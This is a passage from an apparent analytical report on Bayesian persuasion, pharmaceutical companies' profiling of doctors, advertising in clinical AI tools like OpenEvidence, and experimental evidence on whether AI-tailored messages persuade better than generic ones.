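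Real doctors don't come in a fixed number of types, so the sender can divide the range of beliefs into bands of width ε and treat each doctor as if she were at the hardest-to-persuade end of her band. Rounding in this direction is safe because a doctor who is slightly easier to persuade than the sender assumed will still act. Harris and colleagues prove that the sender's payoff falls short of the best possible by at most a fixed multiple of ε, and that the calculation remains fast even with infinitely many types.

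A similar method works when the oracle makes mistakes. Suppose the simulated belief is within δ of the real one with probability at least 1 − γ. The sender assumes that every doctor is δ harder to persuade than in the simulation. This guarantees the sender at least a fraction 1 − γ of what it would get with a perfect oracle, minus a loss proportional to δ. The gain from simulation therefore declines gradually as the simulation becomes less accurate.

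The calculation becomes hard, however, when queries can sort doctors in arbitrary ways, such as by specialty, region or medical school, and not just by how easily they are persuaded. Harris and colleagues prove that choosing the best K queries is then *NP-complete*, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This gives doctors little protection, since a company needs only a good set of questions, not the best one. Having more treatments to choose from may even make profiling easier, because with more than two options, a single simulated choice can sometimes reveal the recipient's belief completely.

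In the model of Harris and colleagues, the recipient already sees the message policy, so telling her about the queries makes no difference. A ready doctor who can see that the software recommends the drug for 30 unsuitable patients already knows how far to trust it, and telling her that the company simulated her to choose this rule won't recover the 0.2 she lost. But if a doctor can't see the rule and assumes that she has the same software as her cautious colleagues, she will think that its recommendations are right 75% of the time. If she were told that the company has classed her as ready, she would learn that the true figure is 50%.

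### What ignorance costs the sender

A sender that can't learn the recipient's type can look for a policy that works tolerably well for every type, which economists call *robust persuasion*. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, study a sender that doesn't know what else the recipient might find out. The sender first keeps only the policies with the best worst-case result, then picks the one among them that would do best if its own assumptions were correct.

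When there are only two possible facts, as in the drug example, full disclosure is the only policy left. The 60-patient rule is risky because it leaves a ready doctor at exactly 50%. Suppose a colleague can confirm that the drug suits one of the 60 patients. Only 29 of the other 59 would benefit, or 49%, so the doctor refuses the drug to all of them and the company gets one prescription instead of 60. Full disclosure brings 30 prescriptions whatever the colleague says. With more possible facts, however, even a very careful sender may hide some of them. In Dworczak and Pavan's version of the prosecutor example, a defendant may be innocent, guilty of a misdemeanour or guilty of a felony. The prosecutor always reveals innocence but doesn't reveal how serious the crime was.

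This worst case is extreme because it assumes a second source that knows the truth and wants to thwart the sender. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) shows that a sender who is only very slightly unsure of the recipient's preferences almost always gets nearly as much as one who knows them exactly. The paper's exception is a job candidate who hopes for a long-term contract from a recruiter who is almost indifferent between long-term and short-term ones. If the recruiter likes long-term contracts even a tiny bit less than the candidate thought, the recruiter will never offer one, and the candidate's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to below 0.1. The drug company, however, can guard against a small mistake about the threshold by recommending the drug to slightly fewer unsuitable patients.

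How much a sender loses by knowing less about the recipient depends on what it still knows. According to *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021), a sender who knows nothing about the recipient's preferences has no policy that performs well whatever those preferences are. If it knows only the order in which the recipient ranks the possible facts (for example, that a doctor is more willing to prescribe a drug the more it helps), it can guarantee a success rate within 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, of what full knowledge would give. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021) considers a politician who knows the average of voters' thresholds but not how they are spread around it, and who plans for the least favourable spread.

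A drug company with prescribing records is perhaps closest to the sender in Rosenthal (2025), *Data-Driven Persuasion*. That sender sees what a population of similar people chose in the past, but not the information behind those choices. It considers every prior belief that could explain the choices and picks the messages that do best under the least favorable one. Records of past choices therefore narrow the range of beliefs a doctor might hold, but do not identify which one the doctor holds.

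### Learning from one doctor after another

A sender can also start out ignorant and learn by trial and error. Researchers who study *online persuasion* measure such a sender by its *regret*, the total payoff it loses over T encounters compared with a better-informed sender, usually one that uses the best single policy chosen with hindsight. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023) allows an adversary to choose each new recipient's type. Its algorithm keeps regret to roughly the square root of T, while the best earlier guarantee was T to the power 4/5. The guaranteed limit on the average loss per doctor therefore shrinks as the company meets more doctors. A hundred times as many encounters cut that limit about tenfold, compared with a factor of about 2.5 under the earlier guarantee.

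In the two-type example, though, even a learner that is perfect by the standard of the best single policy would get only 40 prescriptions per 100 patients, because it learns the mix of doctors it faces but not which type each doctor is. To reach 50, it has to recognise individual doctors, by following them over time or by simulating them.

*Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) points out that the first models in this field also assumed that the sender knew all the possible types, each type's preferences and the prior. Later models assumed that the sender knew the preferences but not the prior, and *Without a Clue* assumes that the sender knows neither.

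Doctors also have sources, such as colleagues and guidelines, that the sender can't see. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026) show in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* that a sender can learn about these by watching what people do. Their example is an online marketplace whose customers all check the same review site before buying. The marketplace varies the strength of its own evidence and records how often customers buy. The purchase rate changes in jumps, one for each kind of review that customers might have read. The position of a jump shows how strongly that kind of review sways customers, and its size shows how common such reviews are. A binary search finds the jumps without testing every level of evidence.

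This kind of learning is slow. Vurankaya and Topcu guarantee that regret over T encounters grows no faster than about T to the power 3/4, so guaranteeing a tenfold cut in the average loss takes 10,000 times as many encounters. Their sender must also know the prior, the recipient's preferences and the truth in each case, which for a drug company would mean knowing which patients really benefit. The outside source must stay the same, and the final policy can take exponentially long to compute. A company that already has a good model of each doctor avoids most of these difficulties.

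### Can a language model predict a doctor's response?

How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on what the sender would do without it. Suppose a system sorts doctors into ready and cautious and is equally accurate for both types. When it labels a doctor ready, the company can move her to the 60-patient rule, but if the label is wrong, the company loses the 40 prescriptions she would otherwise have written. The move increases prescriptions on average only if 60 times the system's accuracy is more than 40. A system that is right less than two-thirds of the time doesn't help the company, even if it does better than chance. At 80% accuracy the company gets 44 prescriptions per 100 patients, and at 90% it gets 47. Errors also affect patients. A cautious doctor wrongly labeled ready stops trusting the recommendations, so her 30 suitable patients don't get the drug.

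Harris and colleagues suggest language models as one possible oracle, citing several experiments. In one by James Brand and colleagues, models acting as shoppers bought less as prices rose, and the amounts they were willing to pay matched those in a survey of real consumers. Other researchers found that models given a suitable description behaved like members of a particular demographic group. But these results are mostly about averages. A model could reproduce the average doctor's response perfectly without showing whether Dr Adams is ready or cautious, which is all the company in the example needs to know.

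Harris and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, on a small persuasion problem. They told it that a stranger in a seedy-looking alley was offering it a designer bag for sale. It would gain 1 by buying a real bag and lose 1 by buying a fake, the same payoffs as the doctor's in the one-doctor example. GPT-4 reasoned correctly in all three exchanges they report. This shows that a model can reason like the theory's ideal recipient, but real people often depart from Bayes' rule, as the students in the urn experiment did. Newer models reason far better than GPT-4, but they aren't necessarily better at imitating someone who gives too little weight to how rarely a drug helps. To do that, a system needs data on how that particular person has responded before.

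The sender can benefit from predicting the recipient's beliefs whether or not they are true. Harris and colleagues find that their results hold, with minor changes, when the recipient has picked up false information and acts on it as if it were true. A system that knows a doctor has misread a trial can therefore exploit the misreading as well as it could a sound belief.

Doctors who rely on AI may be the easiest to simulate. Harris and colleagues note that a sender may be able to simulate a recipient directly if she is an AI agent or depends heavily on one. If Dr Adams usually does what her chatbot suggests, a company can show its message to the same chatbot and see how the advice changes, without knowing anything else about her.

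## What do companies know about individual clinicians, and how do they use it?

A company can aim a message at Dr Adams's doubts only if it knows about them, and in the United States it can buy much of the information it needs. Pharmacies record who wrote each prescription, and *Following the Script* (Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 2007) reported that most of them were selling those records to data brokers. The largest broker, IMS Health, had records of about 70% of the prescriptions filled in community pharmacies. The records left out patients' names and identified doctors only by number, but brokers could match the numbers to names by licensing a database from the American Medical Association, which covers every US physician, including non-members.

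Adriane Fugh-Berman is a physician who studies drug marketing, and Shahram Ahari used to sell drugs for Eli Lilly. They are not neutral, because their article draws on testimony Ahari gave as a paid expert witness for New Hampshire when the state was defending its ban on the commercial sale of prescribing records. But they also quote the industry's trade press and manuals, which are just as explicit. A Merck training guide tells representatives to use each physician's report "to develop a strategy to change those prescriptions into Merck prescriptions".

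Companies ranked doctors from one to ten by how much they prescribed, and gave the most attention to the highest prescribers. They also pursued specialists who wrote few prescriptions, because family doctors often continue for years the drugs a specialist started.

A prescribing record shows what a doctor prescribes but not why. A doctor who rarely prescribes a new blood thinner may doubt its benefit, like Adams, or fear bleeding, like Brook. Companies added other data to find out the reason. In a 2003 trade article, a consultant at IMS recommended sorting doctors by their "attitudes, beliefs, and values" as well as their prescriptions, and one marketing firm sold the association's database with "psychographic" information already attached.

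Companies have since gained other sources of data. US drug and device makers must report the meals, fees and travel they give physicians, and the government publishes the figures by name in the Open Payments database. Congress wanted to expose conflicts of interest, but a rival company's sales team can also read the database. Clinical apps record what doctors look up. The *Privacy Policy* of epocrates, a widely used drug-reference app, allows the company to share data on users' behaviour with clients and prospective clients such as drug companies.

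Questions typed into a clinical AI tool can reveal even more. OpenEvidence collects search queries, advertising identifiers and signals that link a person's devices, according to Wyse's *OpenEvidence review*. The company says it doesn't share users' questions or conversations, but advertisers could still benefit if the platform uses them to choose which doctors see an ad.

Doctors have limited control over how companies use their data. In 2006 the American Medical Association began letting physicians withhold most of their prescribing data from sales representatives and their direct managers, but more senior staff kept full access. Representatives could still see which category a doctor fell into, such as "early adopter". Some states tried to ban the trade in prescribing data, until the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's restrictions in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* in 2011.

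### A script for each type of doctor

Sales representatives tailored messages to doctors long before software did. Ahari described how he handled the types of doctors he met while working for Eli Lilly.

| Type of doctor | The representative's approach |
|---|---|
| Friendly | Bring samples and lunches as a friend would, rarely mention the drug, and later ask for prescriptions as a favour |
| Sceptical | Bring journal articles that answer the doctor's particular objection, ask her to explain them, then ask her to try the drug where her own explanation supports it |
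| Prefers a competing drug | Find out why, then offer more attention or argue for the drug in a narrower group of patients |
| Agrees with everything to end the visit | Treat the agreement as a promise and check it against her prescribing data |
| Refuses to see representatives | Feed and brief her staff, who may pass the message on |

The approach to sceptics most resembles what the chatbot did with Adams and Brook. The representative works out what the doctor believes is wrong with the drug and selects true evidence against that belief. The approach to doctors who refuse visits is covert influence in the strict sense, because the doctor hears the company's message from a colleague without knowing its source. Ahari said that doctors discount information from a representative but not from a co-worker.

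This is one man's account, and other representatives may have worked differently. A second former representative, Kathleen Slattery-Moschkau, gave a similar account in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* (2005). She said that her colleagues knew "to the dime" what doctors prescribed, built personality profiles of them and learned a pitch for each personality. Representatives don't always need a broker to learn about doctors' prescribing. *Characterizing the interaction between physicians, pharmacists and pharmaceutical representatives* reports interviews in a middle-income country in which some representatives said that friendly pharmacists told them which doctors had stopped prescribing their product.

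### Next best action

A representative can handle only so many doctors and scripts. "Next best action" software, which drug companies took up during the 2010s, automates the choice of what to do next with each doctor. It uses prescribing data and records of past visits, opened emails and clicks to score each available action for each doctor, such as a visit about safety data, an email about dosing, an invitation to a webinar, or no contact this week. The software then suggests the highest-scoring action to the representative or sends the email itself, and updates its scores based on the doctor's response.

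The software's recommendations depend on what the company sets it to maximise. Suppose Adams would write two prescriptions a month without a visit and three after a visit about strokes, while Brook would write about eight with or without a visit. A system that looks for the biggest prescribers sends the representative to Brook, while one that looks for the biggest predicted change from a visit, which marketers call uplift, sends the representative to Adams. This matches the earlier model, in which a company gains nothing by informing a doctor whose prior is already above her threshold.

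Prescribing data can take weeks to arrive, so a company may use quicker signals instead, such as opened emails or accepted visits. Neither those signals nor the number of prescriptions measures whether patients got better. Companies normally restrict the software to messages that their legal and medical reviewers have approved. This helps keep each message accurate, but the software still selects which approved message each doctor sees.

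The software can tailor messages to a doctor's beliefs without representing those beliefs explicitly. For example, it may learn that doctors with a certain history respond to the data on bleeding, even though it has no variable for "fears bleeding". A company could therefore target doctors' beliefs without anyone there having decided to, and an auditor who searched the system for a list of those beliefs wouldn't find one.

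### Does promotion change prescribing?

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of free drug samples. In *Do drug samples influence resident prescribing behavior?*, Adair and Holmgren (2005) allowed some of the trainee doctors at a US clinic to use samples, asked the others not to, and examined 390 decisions to start a drug. Doctors with samples chose an unadvertised drug 65% of the time, compared with 73% for those without, and an over-the-counter drug 25% of the time, compared with 39%. The trial had only 29 doctors, but they were assigned at random, so existing enthusiasm for the advertised drugs is unlikely to explain the differences.

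A much larger study, *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017), followed 2,126 physicians at 19 teaching hospitals that restricted sales visits and compared them with 24,593 similar physicians elsewhere. The promoted drugs' average market share was 19.3% before the restrictions and fell by 1.67 percentage points, or about 9% of the starting level. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the 11 hospitals that limited gifts, limited access and enforced the rules, but at only one of the other eight. Hospitals chose their own policies, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Still, prescribing changed more consistently under the stricter policies, as one would expect if sales visits influenced prescribing.

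Studies of gifts find larger differences that are harder to interpret. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) linked payment records to the prescriptions of 279,669 physicians. Those who had received a single meal promoting a drug, usually worth less than $20, were more likely to prescribe it over its alternatives. The odds were 18% higher for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and more than twice as high for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Some of this difference is surely selection, since representatives bring meals to doctors who already favor the drug.

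Promotion therefore seems to change prescribing, though only modestly for any one doctor. None of these studies separates the effect of tailoring from that of the samples, visits and meals themselves. The studies also measure prescriptions, not patients' health, and some of the promoted drugs may have been the better choice for some patients.

### Advertising in clinical AI

By early 2026 OpenEvidence was earning advertising revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year, according to MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?*. Its privacy policy allows it to use clinicians' activity, including the topics they engage with, to match ads to their specialties and interests. Ads appear in the few seconds while the system prepares an answer, and the company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, says they disappear once the answer is ready. One of the company's investors told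 MedCity News that drugmakers value reaching doctors at the moment of a search.

In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) describes the answers and the ads as coming from "fully unconnected systems" and promises that advertisers will never be able to influence an answer. The policy also permits contextual advertising, which means ads chosen to suit what the user is reading or asking about. These statements are compatible if the topic of a question helps select the ad but the ad has no effect on the answer. The policy allows the company to change it at any time by posting a new version. In the persuasion model, this is a weak form of commitment, although a company whose business depends on doctors' trust would lose a lot by breaking its word.

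Even if the two systems are completely separate, their effects on the reader combine. Suppose Adams thinks there is a 40% chance that the new drug is better for her patient, and she needs to reach 60% to prescribe it. An honest answer that doubles the odds takes her to 57%, so she doesn't prescribe it. If an ad has first nudged her to 45%, the same answer takes her to 62%, and she does.

Doximity also depends on drug companies' marketing budgets. It had revenue of $570.4 million in its 2025 financial year, most of it from marketing products, according to Sacra's *Ad-Funded Physician Adoption and Enterprise Expansion*. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* lists Doximity and OpenEvidence among the platforms that accept targeted drug ads, and contrasts them with UpToDate, an established medical reference that doesn't. In its *Patient Information*,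 Doximity promises not to share members' email addresses or private office lines with anyone except colleagues they choose. This promise doesn't address advertising in AI answers.

### Ads, sponsored answers and tailored answers

OpenEvidence shows ads alongside its answers and reserves the right to tailor those ads to the doctor. It would be more serious if an advertiser paid to change the answer itself. There is no public evidence that this has happened at OpenEvidence or Doximity, and OpenEvidence explicitly rules it out. The worry is still plausible, because the medical records company Practice Fusion took a drug maker's money to shape its clinical alerts.

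Drug companies can also affect answers without paying the platform. EMARKETER warns them that doctors may never see their products in AI searches unless information about the drugs is current, accurate and highly visible to AI platforms. The platform's choice of sources can make an answer one-sided even when no advertiser has influenced it. In *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, Nobes, Sanders and colleagues ask how anyone can know that OpenEvidence's summaries represent all the evidence when it doesn't have access to every journal. They write for Open Pharma, a group concerned with research that drug companies sponsor, and worry that the system may undervalue studies of routine care.

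A third practice would be tailoring answers to a doctor's inferred beliefs, but there is no public evidence that either company does this. OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (2025) mention "personalized information", but the phrase covers everything from medical news to emails and doesn't show that two doctors would get different answers to the same question. Nadler told MedCity News that the company learns from clinicians' conversations how they reason through hard cases and uses this to improve its own reasoning. The same knowledge could help a company persuade doctors, but his statement isn't evidence that OpenEvidence uses it that way.

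Verified clinicians could test for such tailoring by asking identical questions from accounts with different histories. Other people would find this harder. The medical librarian Michelle Kraft, quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, said she couldn't tell whether to recommend OpenEvidence because it had locked her out. Since 27 April 2026 OpenEvidence has also blocked access from the European Union and the United Kingdom, citing uncertainty about AI regulation.

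### Free integration with hospital records

On 3 December 2026 OpenEvidence offered every US hospital and medical practice a free connection between its system and their patient records (Hughes 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The offer covers any certified record system, with no licence or integration fees, according to Pennic (2026) in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*. Once connected, the system can use a patient's details, such as several years of blood pressure readings, in its answers. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, six months after launch, more than 60% of questions drew on the patient's record.

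This tailors answers to the patient, as ordinary decision support does, and should make them more useful. The offer includes the contract that US privacy law requires before an outside company handles patients' data for a hospital. Such contracts protect patients' information, but they aren't designed to stop a company from building a profile of the doctor.

Pennic doesn't mention whether the free version carries advertising. Earlier hospital versions did. In May 2026, Cedars-Sinai, Mount Sinai and Sutter Health were using the ad-supported model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature*. Nadler said then that the company was developing an ad-free version for large hospital systems that wanted one.

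### Are free tools worth the advertising?

The main argument for these tools is that they give more doctors access to good reference information. A doctor in a large hospital usually has a subscription to a good reference service through her employer, but one in a small rural practice may not. Rural doctors told The New York Times that the technology had won them over. One of them, Ben Long of Corinth, Mississippi, considers himself an AI sceptic but now uses OpenEvidence as "a consultant, a thought partner". Doctors can also learn about new treatments from relevant ads. In a survey cited by Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 74% of physicians found information from drug company representatives at least somewhat useful, though only 9% called it very accurate.

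Fugh-Berman and Ahari reply that if sales visits were really education, companies would provide them to every doctor, not just those who affect market share. This objection is weaker against OpenEvidence, which gives the same free service to any verified clinician, but it still applies to the ads.

Shaun Miller of Cedars-Sinai defended the arrangement to Fierce Healthcare by pointing out that medical journals have long carried advertising. But a printed journal shows every reader the same page, and its publisher can't tell what question a reader has in mind. Journals also have a rule against selling ads for placement next to articles on the same product, as EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* notes. EBSCO says some AI tools now do what the rule forbids, and it urges doctors to avoid tools with drug ads altogether. EBSCO sells a competing subscription service, so it stands to gain if doctors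 follow that advice.

According to Populer's *AI powered CDS in medicine navigating advertising challenges and ethical standards*, Singh and Mello accept in a *JAMA* commentary that advertising widens access, but they want clear labels, ads kept separate from answers, and strict limits on matching ads to specific questions. The limits on matching would cost the platforms most, because the timing and relevance of the ads are much of what drug companies pay for.

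Ad prices suggest that an ad can be profitable even if it rarely changes a doctor's decision. Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity* estimates that advertisers pay $70 to $150 or more per thousand views, or roughly 10 cents per view. If an extra prescription earns the company $500, the ad breaks even when it changes one decision in every 5,000 views. At that rate, a doctor who saw ten such ads a day would change fewer than one decision a year on average, so she could sincerely report that advertising had never influenced her.

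## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

Drug companies tailor messages to doctors because they expect tailored messages to work better. Researchers have tested that expectation mostly on the general public, with language models writing the messages. There is strong evidence that AI messages change people's minds, but that doesn't show they change minds more when the AI knows something about the person. This extra effect looks small in the largest experiment, and a well-known result in favour of tailoring lost its statistical significance in September 2026, when the researchers corrected a calculation.

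### AI messages change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with language models. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, people moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. A month later, participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

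An election experiment found a similar effect. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the study, published in *Nature*, in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

Language models persuade about as well as people do, on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between the two, with 17,422 participants, and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The results varied widely, and the models, which ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, are all now old. Only one of the 12 comparisons used a tailored message, so the meta-analysis can't show whether tailoring helps.

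### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

To measure what tailoring adds, researchers need to compare a tailored message with a good generic one by the same writer. Many experiments instead compare a message that fits the reader with one meant for somebody else. If extraverts prefer an ad written for extraverts to one written for introverts, tailoring may have made the first ad more appealing, but the second ad may equally have put them off.

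*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people. The researchers used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write short ads and appeals aimed at particular personalities or moral outlooks, such as an iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants judged the messages and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Of the 33 effects they tested, 20 were statistically significant in the expected direction. Matching worked fairly reliably for openness and extraversion but not for agreeableness. In one experiment, each standard deviation of extraversion added $33 to what people would pay for the phone when they saw the ad for extraverts. But when each person saw only one version of an ad, matching improved their opinion of it without clearly changing what they would pay.

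*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found the same pattern for ten real political ads from Facebook. In two samples, of 440 and 804 people, participants rated an ad as more persuasive the better it fitted their own level of openness. This study, too, compared better matches with worse ones.

Only the last experiment by Matz and colleagues included generic ads. The researchers already knew the personalities of its 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote each participant a personal ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. People who first saw the personal ad for Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, on a scale that ran to $2,000. For the sneakers, the difference was about $5, which could easily be chance. Perhaps there is more to personalise in an ad for a trip than in one for shoes.

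### What the 64.4% figure means

The most quoted evidence for tailoring is a debating experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 Americans for 600 ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly chosen side against another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

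When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant ended up in greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates with a human who didn't have them. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose half the people who debate a human end up at least mildly on the opponent's side, odds of 1 to 1. Raising the odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, a probability of 64.4%, which is about 14 percentage points higher. If the probability started at 10%, the same rise in odds would raise it to only about 17%.

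The often-quoted 64.4% comes from the same arithmetic. It is based on pairs of people, one who debated GPT-4 when it had the six facts and one who debated an uninformed human. Excluding pairs in which both opponents were equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The figure is not the share of people whose minds GPT-4 changed.

Measuring the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with personal facts to GPT-4 without them, because a comparison with an uninformed human also includes the difference between GPT-4 and people. Even without the facts, GPT-4 had 21.9% higher odds of persuasion than humans, although that difference could be chance. GPT-4's odds were 48.7% higher with the facts than without them, which the original article called significant, with a p-value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September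 2026) reported a calculation error and changed the p-value to 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. In paired comparisons, these odds mean that GPT-4 with the facts would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time, though the true figure could plausibly be from 49% to 69%.

Salvi and colleagues now accept that their experiment can't establish whether tailoring gave GPT-4 an advantage, probably because each group was small. The result still favours tailoring. If the advantage is real, it probably came from what GPT-4 wrote about, since its writing style was much the same with and without facts about the person. Humans got no measurable benefit from the same information, but they had to read it and work out how to use it within a time limit.

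### How much does tailoring add?

Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample and gave their models better information. Some models received the participant's starting score on the issue and written explanation of it, which is much more like knowing what Dr Adams doubts than knowing her age. The researchers also trained models on these data plus nine facts such as age, gender and party, and trained a separate scoring model to choose the best reply for each person.

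On average, tailoring moved people an extra 0.43 points out of 100 (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. The effect is probably real, but it is less than a twentieth of the 9.4 points that an average conversation moved people, and other changes to the models had much larger effects.

| Change to the system | Extra movement, in points out of 100 |
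|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking each reply with a scoring model (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ in *post-training*, the training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The scoring model is another kind of post-training. It learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies tended to change people's minds, then chose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.

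Smaller experiments had similar results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 participants' demographic details as it wrote them political messages. The messages persuaded people, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive overall than the untailored ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial US issues and found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

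A tailored message can still fail to persuade. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues gave 835 Americans texts on ten political questions. GPT-4 tailored its texts to each reader's profile, but they changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The study had no untailored GPT-4 text for comparison, so it can't show how much tailoring added.

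Tailoring could still work despite this evidence. After two of the researchers behind the ChatGPT ad experiments objected to the null result, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that other methods might work better, since the test used only one model and one way of prompting it.

### When the system gets the person wrong

A real system will often misjudge people, so the average benefit of tailoring also depends on how well mismatched messages work. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested this in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* with social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Participants read six posts and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, and some fitted the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Others fitted the opposite profile, so a young, left-wing, non-religious woman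 might get an appeal meant for an older, right-wing, religious man. Humans wrote half of the posts each participant saw, and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

In the first study, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more than generic ones but received a larger share of donors' money than wrongly tailored ones. In the second, with 642 people, each correctly tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one.

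Readers' ratings of the GPT-4.5 posts in the second study show almost the opposite pattern. On a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, tailored and generic posts scored about the same (4.93 and 4.94), while wrongly tailored ones scored 4.55. The ratings suggest that a charity would risk annoying people for no gain by tailoring its posts, whereas the donations, which combine human and AI posts, suggest that it would gain when it guessed right and lose almost nothing when it guessed wrong. The donations are better evidence because people gave up real money, though only small amounts.

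### Chatbots that remember, and chatbots that sense

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but a doctor may use the same tool for years. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot started afresh every day. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The study measures whether people become more receptive to a system that knows them, since the chatbots weren't trying to persuade anyone of anything specific. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds such systems.

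Participants noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first day, people with personalised chatbots were less inclined to take the advice, by roughly 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them too soon. But on the first day the chatbot with a memory had nothing stored yet, only instructions to personalise, so those instructions may have caused this effect.

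Familiarity had a clearer effect than personalisation. In all three groups, people became more willing to take the chatbot's advice as the days went by. They also revealed more about themselves, and their disclosure increased fastest with the chatbot that remembered them. A sender who wants to learn people's beliefs could therefore benefit from giving the chatbot a memory, even if that doesn't make its advice more persuasive.

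A small experiment with body sensors found a much larger effect. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size, and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against their opinions. Sometimes the model secretly received the measurements. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole experiment, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without.

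These numbers deserve little weight. The sample was small, and only the sensing chatbot had instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. It also asked fewer questions, so participants may have responded to a more assertive style. A preliminary test does show that the measurements changed what the model wrote. Judges saw it adapt to emotion in nearly every reply when it had both the data and the instruction to use them, but in only 15% of replies when it had the instruction alone. It is still unknown whether the body signals made the arguments more convincing.

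### Why do the results differ?

The main comparisons between tailored and generic AI messages differ in almost every respect.

| Experiment | What the AI knew | Format | What people did | Gain over generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | Personality | Written ad | Said what they would pay | $117 for a trip, none clear for sneakers |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Debate | Rated agreement | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
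| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic details | Written message | Gave an opinion | None detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographics | Conversation | Rated agreement | 0.43 points out of 100 |

The studies may disagree less than they appear to. The confidence interval in the debate experiment includes zero, so the result is also consistent with a benefit as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Small experiments that happen to produce large effects also attract more attention than those that don't.

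Reliance on demographic data can't fully explain the null results. Age and political party reveal little about why someone opposes a policy, just as Adams's age would reveal little about whether she doubts a drug's benefit or fears its side effects. But when Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's actual opinions and reasons, tailoring still added less than a point.

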